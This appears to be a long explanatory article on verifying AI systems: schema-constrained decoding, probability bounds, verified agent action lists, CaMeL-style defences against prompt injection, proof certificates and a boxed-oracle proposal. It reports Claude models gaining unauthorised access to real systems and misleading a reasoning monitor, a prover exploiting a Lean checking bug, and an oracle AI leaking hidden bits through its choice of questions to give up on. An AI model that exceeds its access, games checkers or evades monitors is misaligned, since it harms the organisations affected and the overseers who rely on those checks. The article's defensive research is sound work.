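Go is a very good setting for finding an AI system's mistakes. The rules determine who won, so there is no dispute about whether a loss was a failure. A simulated game of Go is also a real game of Go, so an attacker can play huge numbers of games without risk, and any weakness it finds will exist in real use too.

When an attacker finds no weakness in a program, the program may be safe, or the attacker may not have been good enough. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, three attackers did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which could have suggested that those versions were robust. But the final attacker beat all three versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

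They still think that training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might produce a fully robust Go program. Defending against a known attack takes little computing, but in their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Faster ways of finding attacks would help, but they would not show whether any weaknesses remained. The checkers proof can rule out further weaknesses because it contains an answer to every move the opponent could make.

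## Language models whose output must fit a schema

People can type anything into a language model, unlike an opponent in Go, who can make only legal moves. Developers can still limit the model's outputs by writing a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may take. Schemas usually describe JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. At each step of text generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema. The technique is popular because software often can't process a reply in the wrong format.

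### From a schema to a set of legal tokens

Suppose a company uses a language model to handle refund requests. Customers can write whatever they like, but the model can give only three replies:

- `{"decision": "approve"}`
- `{"decision": "deny"}`
- `{"decision": "escalate"}`

The last one passes the request to a person. Constrained decoding works as follows:

1. Before the model runs, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the permitted texts. From the grammar it builds an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of how far the reply has got.
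2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
3. The automaton marks the tokens that could still lead to a permitted reply. An opening brace is legal at the very start, but not after the model has written `{"dec`.
4. The software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. It picks the next token, the automaton moves on, and the process returns to step 2.

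If Z is the total probability of the legal tokens, the new probability of a legal token t is

P(t) / Z

Here are some invented probabilities for the moment when the model writes its decision, treating each word as one token:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| deny | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| escalate | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| partial | 0.35 | 0 |
| all others | 0.20 | 0 |

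Z is 0.45, so the probability of each legal word rises by a factor of about 2.2, and "approve" remains three times as likely as "deny". But the model's most likely word was "partial", for a partial refund, which the schema doesn't allow.

Real schemas are harder to enforce because a single token can span several symbols of the grammar, such as a brace and a quotation mark. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method that handles this by computing in advance which combinations of tokens and symbols can occur.

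Nesting is another difficulty, because the simplest automata can't handle arbitrarily deep nesting of brackets. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a system that handles this with context-free grammars.

### What the guarantee covers

Every completed reply parses and contains an allowed value. This holds for every possible input, including one from an attacker, because the automaton doesn't use the input. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training either. In OpenAI's tests, a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93 percent of the time without constrained decoding and every time with it.

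Enforcing a schema guarantees the format of a model's output, but not that the decision in it is right. Approving a fraudulent claim does harm even if the JSON is valid. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the case to worry about as "wrong answer, valid schema". This is harder to detect than malformed output, which causes a visible error, because a wrong approval looks exactly like a right one.

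Even the narrow guarantee has exceptions. A reply that reaches its length limit is cut off and may not parse. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal replaces the structured reply. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, also warns that capital letters may differ from those in the schema. A program that looks for "Escalate" and receives "escalate" could mishandle the request, so the guide recommends ignoring case.

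Providers also support only part of the schema language. Anthropic's system can't enforce a minimum or maximum for a number. If a developer caps refunds at $100, Anthropic's software tools move the cap from the schema to the field's description. Some of the tools then check the finished reply against the original schema, which catches a $500 refund only after the model has written it. OpenAI's system can enforce numerical limits, except on models that customers have fine-tuned. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, on about 10,000 schemas from real use and found gaps in what they supported.

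### How masking can change the decision

Rescaling preserves the relative probabilities of the legal tokens at each step, but not those of whole replies. Suppose the model begins its decision with the fragment "app" 60 percent of the time and with "deny" 40 percent of the time. After "app", it completes the phrase as "apply credit" 90 percent of the time and as "approve" the other 10 percent.

| Decision | Model's own probability | Correct share among legal decisions | Share after masking |
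|---|---|---|---|
| apply credit | 0.54 | – | – |
| approve | 0.06 | 13% | 60% |
| deny | 0.40 | 87% | 40% |

At the first step, both "app" and "deny" are legal, so masking changes nothing. After "app", the only legal completion is "approve", which gets all the probability. Without masking, the model gives "deny" nearly seven times the probability of "approve", but the masked system approves most requests.

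*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more general example. A grammar allows binary strings of five digits, but a string that starts with 0 must consist only of zeros. This leaves 17 legal strings. If the model gives all five-digit strings equal probability, each legal one should have probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 probability 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then forces the rest.

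Grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct this. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to complete a legal reply. In the refund example, "app" gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "deny" gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which restores the correct shares. These chances are hard to calculate for a large grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) discusses ASAp, a method that approximates them. With only three possible replies, a developer can instead compute the model's probability for each complete reply and compare them.

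### Does a schema make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions reduced models' reasoning ability. They tested five models with several wordings of each prompt, and used another model to extract the final answers. In the main experiments they compared free text with a request for a format and with JSON mode, an older feature that ensures valid JSON but not a particular schema. They later added a test of GPT-4o-mini with an enforced schema:

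| Task | Free text | Format requested | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema did better than JSON mode on all three tasks and better than free text on one. The largest losses occurred without the enforced schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the maths problems fell from 76 percent in free text to 49 percent when the prompt specified a JSON schema but no tokens were blocked. On the last-letter task, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, which was then too late to help. JSON mode did well on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose from a list.

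In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argued that the experiment had compared different prompts rather than different ways of decoding. One prompt for JSON mode told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, describing a schema or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Accuracy rose from 77 percent without an enforced schema to 78 percent with one on the maths problems, from 73 to 77 on last letters, and from 41 to 44 on shuffled objects.

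Kurt wrote this for .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding, and tested only one model. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a gain of four points means only six more correct answers. But the criticism of the prompts is sound, and later experiments support it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on maths, science and logic questions in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement also raised the share of validly formatted replies from 55.7 to 92.2 percent.

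Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested performed almost as well, or better, when the prompt asked for a format. One of these, GPT-5.4 nano, failed badly when the system enforced formats other than JSON. With enforced XML, its score on maths problems fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The researchers suspect that its training concentrated on JSON.

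Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that enforcement generally helped when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. For a fixed piece of reasoning, they also proved that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer, as long as the schema permits that answer. If Z_1 to Z_T are the totals of legal probability at each step along the correct answer, then

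P_masked(correct) = P(correct) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Z is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability. The gain is larger when the schema rules out more wrong answers. For example, requiring exactly four letters on the last-letter task helps more than requiring only valid JSON. Rules of this kind raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percent.

The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, whereas Lee and colleagues try to recover it, so enforcing the format can raise scores more under the first scoring method. The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays the same, while in many of Lee and colleagues' tests the reasoning must fit the format too.

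The same formula applies to wrong answers that the schema permits. In the first refund example, masking raises the chance of "deny" from 10 to 22 percent and that of "approve" from 30 to 67 percent. If the right decision is to deny, masking more than doubles the rate of wrong approvals as well as that of correct denials. Without masking, 55 percent of replies would have been invalid, and the company's software could have sent them to a person.

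### Making room for reasoning and for "none of these"

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a schema that permits only a single word leaves little room to work out a difficult answer. *CRANE* (2025) explains this limitation theoretically and adds rules to the output grammar that let the model reason before it answers. This improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on two sets of symbolic reasoning problems.

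Developers can also let the model answer freely and then ask it to convert the answer into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model think before it wrote the structured reply improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Nguyen and colleagues use a variant that takes less computation. The model reasons freely until it produces a particular token, and the system then starts enforcing the schema. This added fewer than 15 tokens to each reply.

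If the reasoning goes inside the schema, the order of the fields matters. Anthropic's system writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional "explanation" field comes after a required "decision" field even if the developer listed the explanation first. The model would then decide before explaining, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A free-text field also means that the set of possible outputs is no longer closed, because the model can write anything in that field. The program that acts on the decision should therefore ignore the explanation.

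Reasoning doesn't help if the schema has no suitable answer. Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, and if the schema doesn't, the system is certain to be wrong. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, warns that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a schema requires the date of an event and someone submits a restaurant review, the model still has to write a date. Developers can allow an empty value or "unknown", and tell the model when to use it.

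"Escalate" has this role in the refund assistant, but it helps only if the model outputs it. In the first example, the model favoured a partial refund, but after masking, "escalate" had only an 11 percent chance. The prompt should say that requests for partial refunds go to a person. A developer who can see the model's probabilities could also use Z as a warning. A Z of 0.45 means that more than half of the model's probability was on decisions the schema forbids, which is a good reason to escalate whichever word the system picks.

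### Bounding how often a model breaks a rule

Masking protects only systems whose developer controls decoding. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the mask. *BEAVER* instead calculates how likely the unmasked model is to satisfy a rule on a given prompt. The rule can be any deterministic program that reads a complete reply and returns yes or no.

The method builds a tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable, and sorts them into those that satisfy the rule, those that break it and those it has not yet resolved. The bounds are:

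- lower bound = total probability of the replies that satisfy the rule
- upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved replies

In the second refund example, the rule is that the decision must be on the list. After one step, "deny" has probability 0.40 and satisfies the rule, while "app" has probability 0.60 and is unresolved. The bounds on the probability that the reply satisfies the rule are therefore 0.40 and 1. Following "app" one step further adds 0.06 for "approve" and rules out the 0.54 for "apply credit", so both bounds become 0.46. For longer replies, some probability usually remains unresolved, but the true value always lies between the bounds, even if the search stops early.

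*BEAVER* reports tests on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, and a classifier judged whether the continuations were toxic. The paper's method certified a prompt as risky if it could prove that the model's continuation would be judged toxic more than 10 percent of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, it certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. With the same computing budget, a method that sampled continuations at random and added up their probabilities certified only 34 as risky, partly because sampling the same continuation twice adds no information.

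The same technique can test whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. For two reasoning models, the researchers looked at cases where the code drafted during the reasoning passed a security check. In 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10 percent chance of failing the check, which someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

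Each bound applies to one prompt, one set of weights and one sampling method, so it does not guarantee how a model behaves on all inputs. Replies in these tests had at most 32 tokens. To cover more prompts, the researchers drew 300 at random from a collection of requests combined with hostile instructions. They found with 95 percent confidence that every model had a more than 10 percent chance of revealing a leaked email address on at least 42 percent of the prompts in the privacy collection. This result does not cover prompts that an attacker writes outside that collection, and checking every possible prompt is impractical because each one took about two minutes.

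## Agents limited to a list of permitted actions

The refund assistant makes one decision, and ordinary software then carries it out. An agent repeats this cycle many times, with the model reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers can restrict an agent to an action list, a fixed set of typed actions that are its only way to affect anything outside itself. An action is typed if it has set fields, such as a file path or a recipient, much like a schema.

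If an agent can act only through a list of permitted actions, researchers can verify the software that carries out its choices instead of the model itself. That software is far smaller than a language model and follows explicit rules.

### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this idea to agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to files and tools. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In their Dafny code, the language model is a procedure with an empty body. The verifier knows only that the procedure returns some action of the permitted type, so it has to allow for every such action at every step. The claim to prove is:

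for every sequence of actions a_1, a_2, a_3, …, every effect the software produces obeys the policy

The declared domain is therefore the set of all possible sequences of actions, instead of all possible prompts. It is infinite, because a file path can be any text. Suppose the software reads a file only after checking that its path lies in a permitted folder. The verifier uses a variable p to stand for any path, so it doesn't have to try each sequence. Either p passes the check and the read is permitted, or p fails and nothing happens. Those two cases cover every path, and induction extends the result from one step to any number of steps.

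A more capable or more hostile model could only choose a different sequence, which the proof already covers.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node does one job, such as reading a file, and the action it returns determines which node runs next. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that moves the agent from node to node, for an interface with four kinds of action. They proved three properties:

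- **File reads:** the agent reads only files whose paths start with a chosen workspace folder.
- **Tools:** the agent calls only tools on a fixed list.
- **Steps:** the agent never takes more than a set number of steps.

If the model returns a forbidden action, the software treats it as a step with no effect.

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework: a short specification, written as a simple machine that responds to actions, and a detailed model of PocketFlow's loop. Dafny checks that the simple machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. It also checks that both descriptions start in matching states, and that the simple machine can match every step of the detailed model with the same action and a corresponding effect. Every run of the detailed model therefore matches a run of the simple machine, so it obeys the policy too.

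Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify each path through an agent's graph. The closed-loop proofs for aircraft took minutes or days of computing, but they had to account for what a neural network would do, whereas Dafny does not examine a neural network here.

Dafny then translates the verified code into Python, which is what actually runs. Moon and Varshney fed the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted effects. This was a test, not a proof, and the trusted base still includes:

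- the policy itself
- the definitions that link the specification to the detailed model
- the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the assumption that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world

The proof also leaves out timing, hardware faults and programs that run at the same time. The policy's file property checks only whether a path begins with the name of the workspace folder, so reading a file elsewhere through a shortcut in that folder would still satisfy the property.

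### A proof that monitored nothing

Formal specifications normally take experts a long time to write, so Moon and Varshney had language models generate the specification, the detailed model and the proof. When writing the specification, a language model might restate what the code does, and the code would then satisfy the specification whether or not it was safe. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety properties has no access to the code.

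Each generated specification also had to pass three tests. It had to be valid Dafny, its proof had to fail when the software removed key parts, and the proof also had to fail when a language model inserted a plausible mistake. A proof that still succeeds after such changes probably doesn't prove much.

Moon and Varshney ran this process on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. For comparison, they repeated both runs with the code available to the property-writing step. All four runs passed every test, but one of the document agent's specifications was empty in the important part.

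The template for the safety properties had a record of tool calls and a list of permitted tools. It had no record of documents, although reading documents was the action that needed control. When the language model could see the code, it recognised that the template didn't fit and left the record of tool calls empty at every step. The property was:

every tool call in the record is on the permitted list

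The property is true of an empty record, because there are no entries to violate it. Dafny accepted the proof, but the specification placed no limit on which documents the agent read. When the language model had no access to the code, it had used the tool-call record to represent documents, so the same property did restrict the agent.

Moon and Varshney suggest a further test to check that each record can contain something. It would catch this mistake, but it wouldn't reveal a property that everyone forgot to include.

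### Permissions that run out

Many tasks need finer rules than a list of tools. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such rules. The language's core, which the researchers verified in the proof assistant Lean, checks each call before the tool runs. In their main example, an agent is allowed to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The core tracks where the text came from, Alice's address in the directory and how many attempts remain. A failed attempt also counts, because the software may be unable to determine whether the email was sent.

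Widening a single-use permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent has two permissions, the first to delete file B once and the second to delete file A once, and the software uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves none for B. The agent can also now delete A twice, for example if someone restores it after the first deletion.

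Shivakumar and colleagues developed checks for whether a new policy still permits every sequence that the old one did. They tested the checks on 51 policy changes they had written. The checks approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the other 30. However, a change that preserves the old sequences can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two preserves them all but also permits an unwanted second email.

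The core also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. The original policy for Alice required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the report, so the agent could have sent her any public text. Shivakumar and colleagues needed an extra rule to prevent this.

Some rules apply to a series of actions that each look harmless alone. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors for such rules on recorded runs from existing benchmarks. The monitors' usefulness depended as much on what the recordings contained as on what the rule language could express. For example, if a recording omits who received a file, a monitor cannot check any rule about recipients.

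### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A language model receives the user's instructions and outside data, such as emails and web pages, as one stream of text. It can't reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in an email may influence what the agent does next. A list of permitted actions limits the possible damage, but the email could still prompt any action on the list. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts the agent further by fixing its plan before the agent reads any outside data.

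CaMeL uses two language models. A planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the outside data but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one.

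Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a reminder and says that his address is in the latest email. The program has three steps:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, which must have the format of an email address.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

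No text in the email can add a fourth step. But the quarantined model could still return the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs rules about data. The interpreter marks the email as untrusted, and the address inherits this mark because it came from the email. A policy can then allow reminders to addresses the user already trusts and require approval for any others.

Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. Willison also worries that people who see too many approval requests will start accepting all of them.

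CaMeL's design provides strong protection, but it came without a formal proof that its tracking of data is sound. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give such a proof for their own programming language, in which developers can build similar agents. Roughly, they prove that changing the untrusted data can't change the probabilities of the trusted results, leaving aside whether the program finishes. A program can make an exception, but only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find. The proof, written in Lean, covers the same interpreter that runs the agents, which avoids one of the gaps between a proof and the running software.

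### How much work protected agents finish

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark of 97 simulated tasks, such as paying a bill or managing a calendar. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on it as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Other teams later ran tests and found a much larger drop in performance.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, compared CaMeL with their own system, KAIROS, and with Progent, in which a language model works out from the task which tool calls to allow. They used the same tasks for each system, with no hostile instructions in the data:

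| Model | No protection | CaMeL | Progent | KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 78.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 31.8% | 32.3% |

The tasks were also run with hostile instructions hidden in the data. With GPT-4.1, the unprotected agent carried them out in 47.0 percent of cases. The rate fell to 11.5 percent with Progent, 2.7 percent with KAIROS and 0.2 percent with CaMeL.

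These results probably understate how useful CaMeL would be with a person present, because nobody was available to approve the actions it blocked. They also come from a single run of each system. But other comparisons had similar results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), for example, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, while Progent and the paper's own system each completed 59.

Policies account for part of the loss in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on as with them off. Their own agent, whose rules are always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without policies.

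The planner is another weak point. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs in which CaMeL used the model MiniMax-M2.7. The program often gathered the necessary information but stopped before the final action. A run that stops there is secure partly because the agent hasn't finished the task.

Newer designs lose less of an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared the ELBA system with CaMeL on four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. In one of the tests with hostile instructions, ELBA completed more tasks than CaMeL with all four models. The 95 percent confidence intervals for its advantage all lay between about 8 and 35 percentage points.

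### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, all of which require this. For example, an online shop might ask a customer to log in before paying, and a planner that hasn't seen the page may not include that step.

GPT-4o completed 53.3 percent of these tasks without protection. With CaMeL, it and the other three models in the main comparison completed none. With DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, GPT-4o completed 30.0 percent. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that coding agents also can't rely on a fixed plan, because they have to respond to events such as failed tests.

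A planner can try to prepare for more situations by writing extra branches, such as one for a browser that is already open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that look at a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps never ran. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of the best models.

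This design fixes the possible sequences of actions, but rules about data are much harder to write for it. An action such as "send email" has a clear meaning that a policy can check, but a click at a point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there.

KAIROS works without a fixed plan. It holds back any effect that its rules can neither approve nor reject, and lets the agent continue on a temporary copy of the files. Once the consequences are clearer, a person or a separate language model decides whether to release the effect. With KAIROS, GPT-4o completed 51.7 percent of Li and colleagues' tasks, almost as many as without protection.

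Much of this usefulness depends on the language model that makes the later decisions. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse everything its rules couldn't approve, it completed 42.7 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, about half as many as before. If its assumptions hold, KAIROS guarantees that no effect leaves the system without a decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct.

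### The assumption that nothing bypasses the list

A proof about a list of permitted actions covers the agent's real effects only if the agent has no other way to act. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes this its only structural assumption about the software that runs the agent, which must be able to intercept every tool call. Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on the same condition, which they call effect exclusivity.

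Hempel and colleagues object that a system that checks only tool calls assumes people have set up the agent so that it can act only through those calls. The system doesn't enforce this. If an agent can write and run a script, the script may open files or contact websites without these effects appearing as tool calls.

KAIROS therefore puts the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a controlled connection to the real one. Every effect, whether it began with a tool or a script, has to leave through the file system, the network or the terminal. Checking adds about two milliseconds to each operation. The guarantee holds only if the virtual machine has no other exits and the monitor works correctly. The benchmark doesn't test this part of the system, because AgentDojo's tools are simulated and Hempel and colleagues had to replace the virtual machine with an adapter.

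Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can also lose a guarantee that each of them has alone. When one CaMeL agent asks another for help, it may include outside data in its request. The second agent treats the request as coming from its user, so data that the first agent had marked as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction. The researchers restored the guarantee by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. The agents then completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

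In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

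The exercises did not use a verified action list, so the incidents don't refute any of the proofs above. But a correct proof about the agent's software could still have missed the problem if it assumed that the environment was isolated. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the misconfigured environment belonged to another organisation.

Anthropic also changed its view of the models' role in the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from July, covered the first three, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped once it recognised that it was not in a simulation, but it carried on in most reruns from an earlier point.

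The model's reasoning could also mislead other safeguards. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A check on effects that ignores the model's explanations would not have this weakness, but it would still need to cover the connection that people had overlooked.

The runs that lacked isolation were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some runs that had internet access. After finding the fourth incident among the missed runs, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

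### What a list of actions cannot express

The broader the permitted actions, the weaker the guarantee. Many agents can use a shell, a program that carries out typed commands and can read, change or delete almost anything the user can. If the list includes "run a shell command", the property "the agent calls only permitted tools" holds whatever the command does, so a proof of it is still valid but rules out little.

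Coding agents usually need something like a shell to run programs and tests. Developers can confine the shell in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network. The protection then comes mainly from the sandbox, which people normally audit instead of proving correct. Moon and Varshney recommend using a sandbox together with a verified layer, so that the sandbox limits the damage if something bypasses that layer. They have not yet tried their method on larger frameworks, whose interfaces may have dozens of kinds of action.

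Other properties can't be written in terms of actions. A policy can require that a message go only to the user, because the recipient is one of the action's fields, but it can't require the message to be true. An agent might report that a test passed when it failed, and the software would treat this as the same permitted action as an honest report, with different text.

Persuasion raises the same difficulty. An agent that can't transfer money might convince its user to do so, and the agent's action list doesn't cover what the user does. Moon and Varshney exclude honesty and manipulation from their guarantee, and Hempel and colleagues exclude any harm that an agent's reply causes by itself. A developer could limit the agent to a few fixed messages, much like Armstrong and O'Rorke's ten-bit Oracle, but the agent could then no longer explain its work.

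## Answers that come with a machine-checked proof

An action list cannot make an agent's reports true. For some questions, though, the agent can supply a certificate with its answer, so people can check the answer instead of trusting the agent. Mathematical proofs are the most widely applicable certificates. A proof can have any length and come from any source, so the possible answers are unlimited, but a fixed rule determines which ones are valid.

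### Finding an answer and checking it

To split 8,051 into prime factors by hand, one can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first prime that divides it evenly is the 23rd, 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication and a quick check that both numbers are prime.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. For a product of two 100-digit primes, trying every prime would take more than 10^96 divisions. Faster methods need far fewer steps, but still much more work than the single multiplication that checks the answer. A wrong answer fails this check no matter who supplies it.

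The factors settle a question about one number, while a proof can settle a claim about infinitely many cases, such as the claim that there is no largest prime. To check a proof, however, the checker has to verify each step of the argument.

### How Lean checks a proof from an untrusted source

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. It separates the search for a proof from the check:

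1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language.
2. A person or an AI system looks for a proof by any method. They can use tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps automatically.
3. Lean turns the result into a proof object that spells out every step.
4. The kernel, a small part of Lean, goes through the object and checks that each step correctly applies one of a fixed set of logical rules.

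To accept "A and B", for example, the kernel requires a proof of A and a proof of B. To accept "if A then B", it requires a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof. A faulty tactic or a dishonest AI can therefore waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false statement.

Machine checking matters most when a proof is too long for anyone to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel needs to examine only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The statement is that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and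 n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

The protection fails if a proof can count as finished without the kernel checking it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success when the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect systems rewarded for accepted proofs to find and exploit any such loophole.

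Some of Lean's features also widen the trusted base. One tactic accepts the result of running compiled code, so anyone who uses it must trust the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have let people "prove" contradictions. A prover that can add axioms can also cheat by assuming what it was supposed to prove. Comparator, a tool from Lean's community, rules out both shortcuts. It checks that a proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

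### A superintelligence that solves only checkable problems

Under one proposal, people might be able to safely use a superintelligent AI that they don't trust by giving it only problems whose answers they can check. In the simplest version, the AI receives a mathematical statement and tries to prove or disprove it. An automatic checker examines the proof and then hides it. People see only "true", "false" or "gave up".

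If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a valid proof and a valid disproof. The AI therefore can't choose between "true" and "false" to suit its own aims, but it can still give up on questions it could answer. The proposal limits this by shutting the AI down if it gives up more than 1 percent of the time. An AI that could solve all of 1,000 questions could still send a hidden message of about 78 bits by choosing which ten or fewer to leave unanswered, compared with 1,000 bits if it could give up as often as it liked. The rule would also shut down an honest AI that receives too many questions it can't answer.

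Such an oracle yields about one bit per question, which is very little for a system that powerful. The proposal therefore moves on to a solver that returns the solution itself, for any problem whose solutions a fast program can check. Computer scientists call these FNP problems. They include finding a program together with a proof that it meets a specification.

Many problems have several valid solutions, which leaves the AI free to choose among them. If asked for a program that sorts lists, it could return one that sorts correctly but also does something harmful that the specification doesn't rule out. Factoring avoids this because each number has only one set of prime factors, but most useful problems have more than one right answer.

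The proposed remedy is to disguise the problem so that the AI can't tell what its choice will affect. Suppose the task is to find a small network inside a larger one, a problem general enough to encode any other FNP problem. The procedure would be:

1. Software renames all the points in both networks at random and keeps the key.
2. The AI finds a match between the renamed networks.
3. The software checks the match and uses the key to translate it back.

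The AI may prefer one match to another, but it doesn't know what the points represent. The original proposal had the AI match two whole networks. That task is not known to be general enough, but the disguise works the same way for both tasks.

Renaming the points leaves the pattern of connections intact. If the networks encode a large body of familiar text, a sufficiently capable AI might recognise the pattern and work out the original names. The proposal acknowledges this possibility. A critic added that an AI that knows enough about the world could predict the problem in advance, which would make the disguise pointless. People would then have to hope that the AI didn't care about the consequences, for example because it only wanted to find the simplest proof. But ensuring that an AI has such a limited goal is an unsolved alignment problem.

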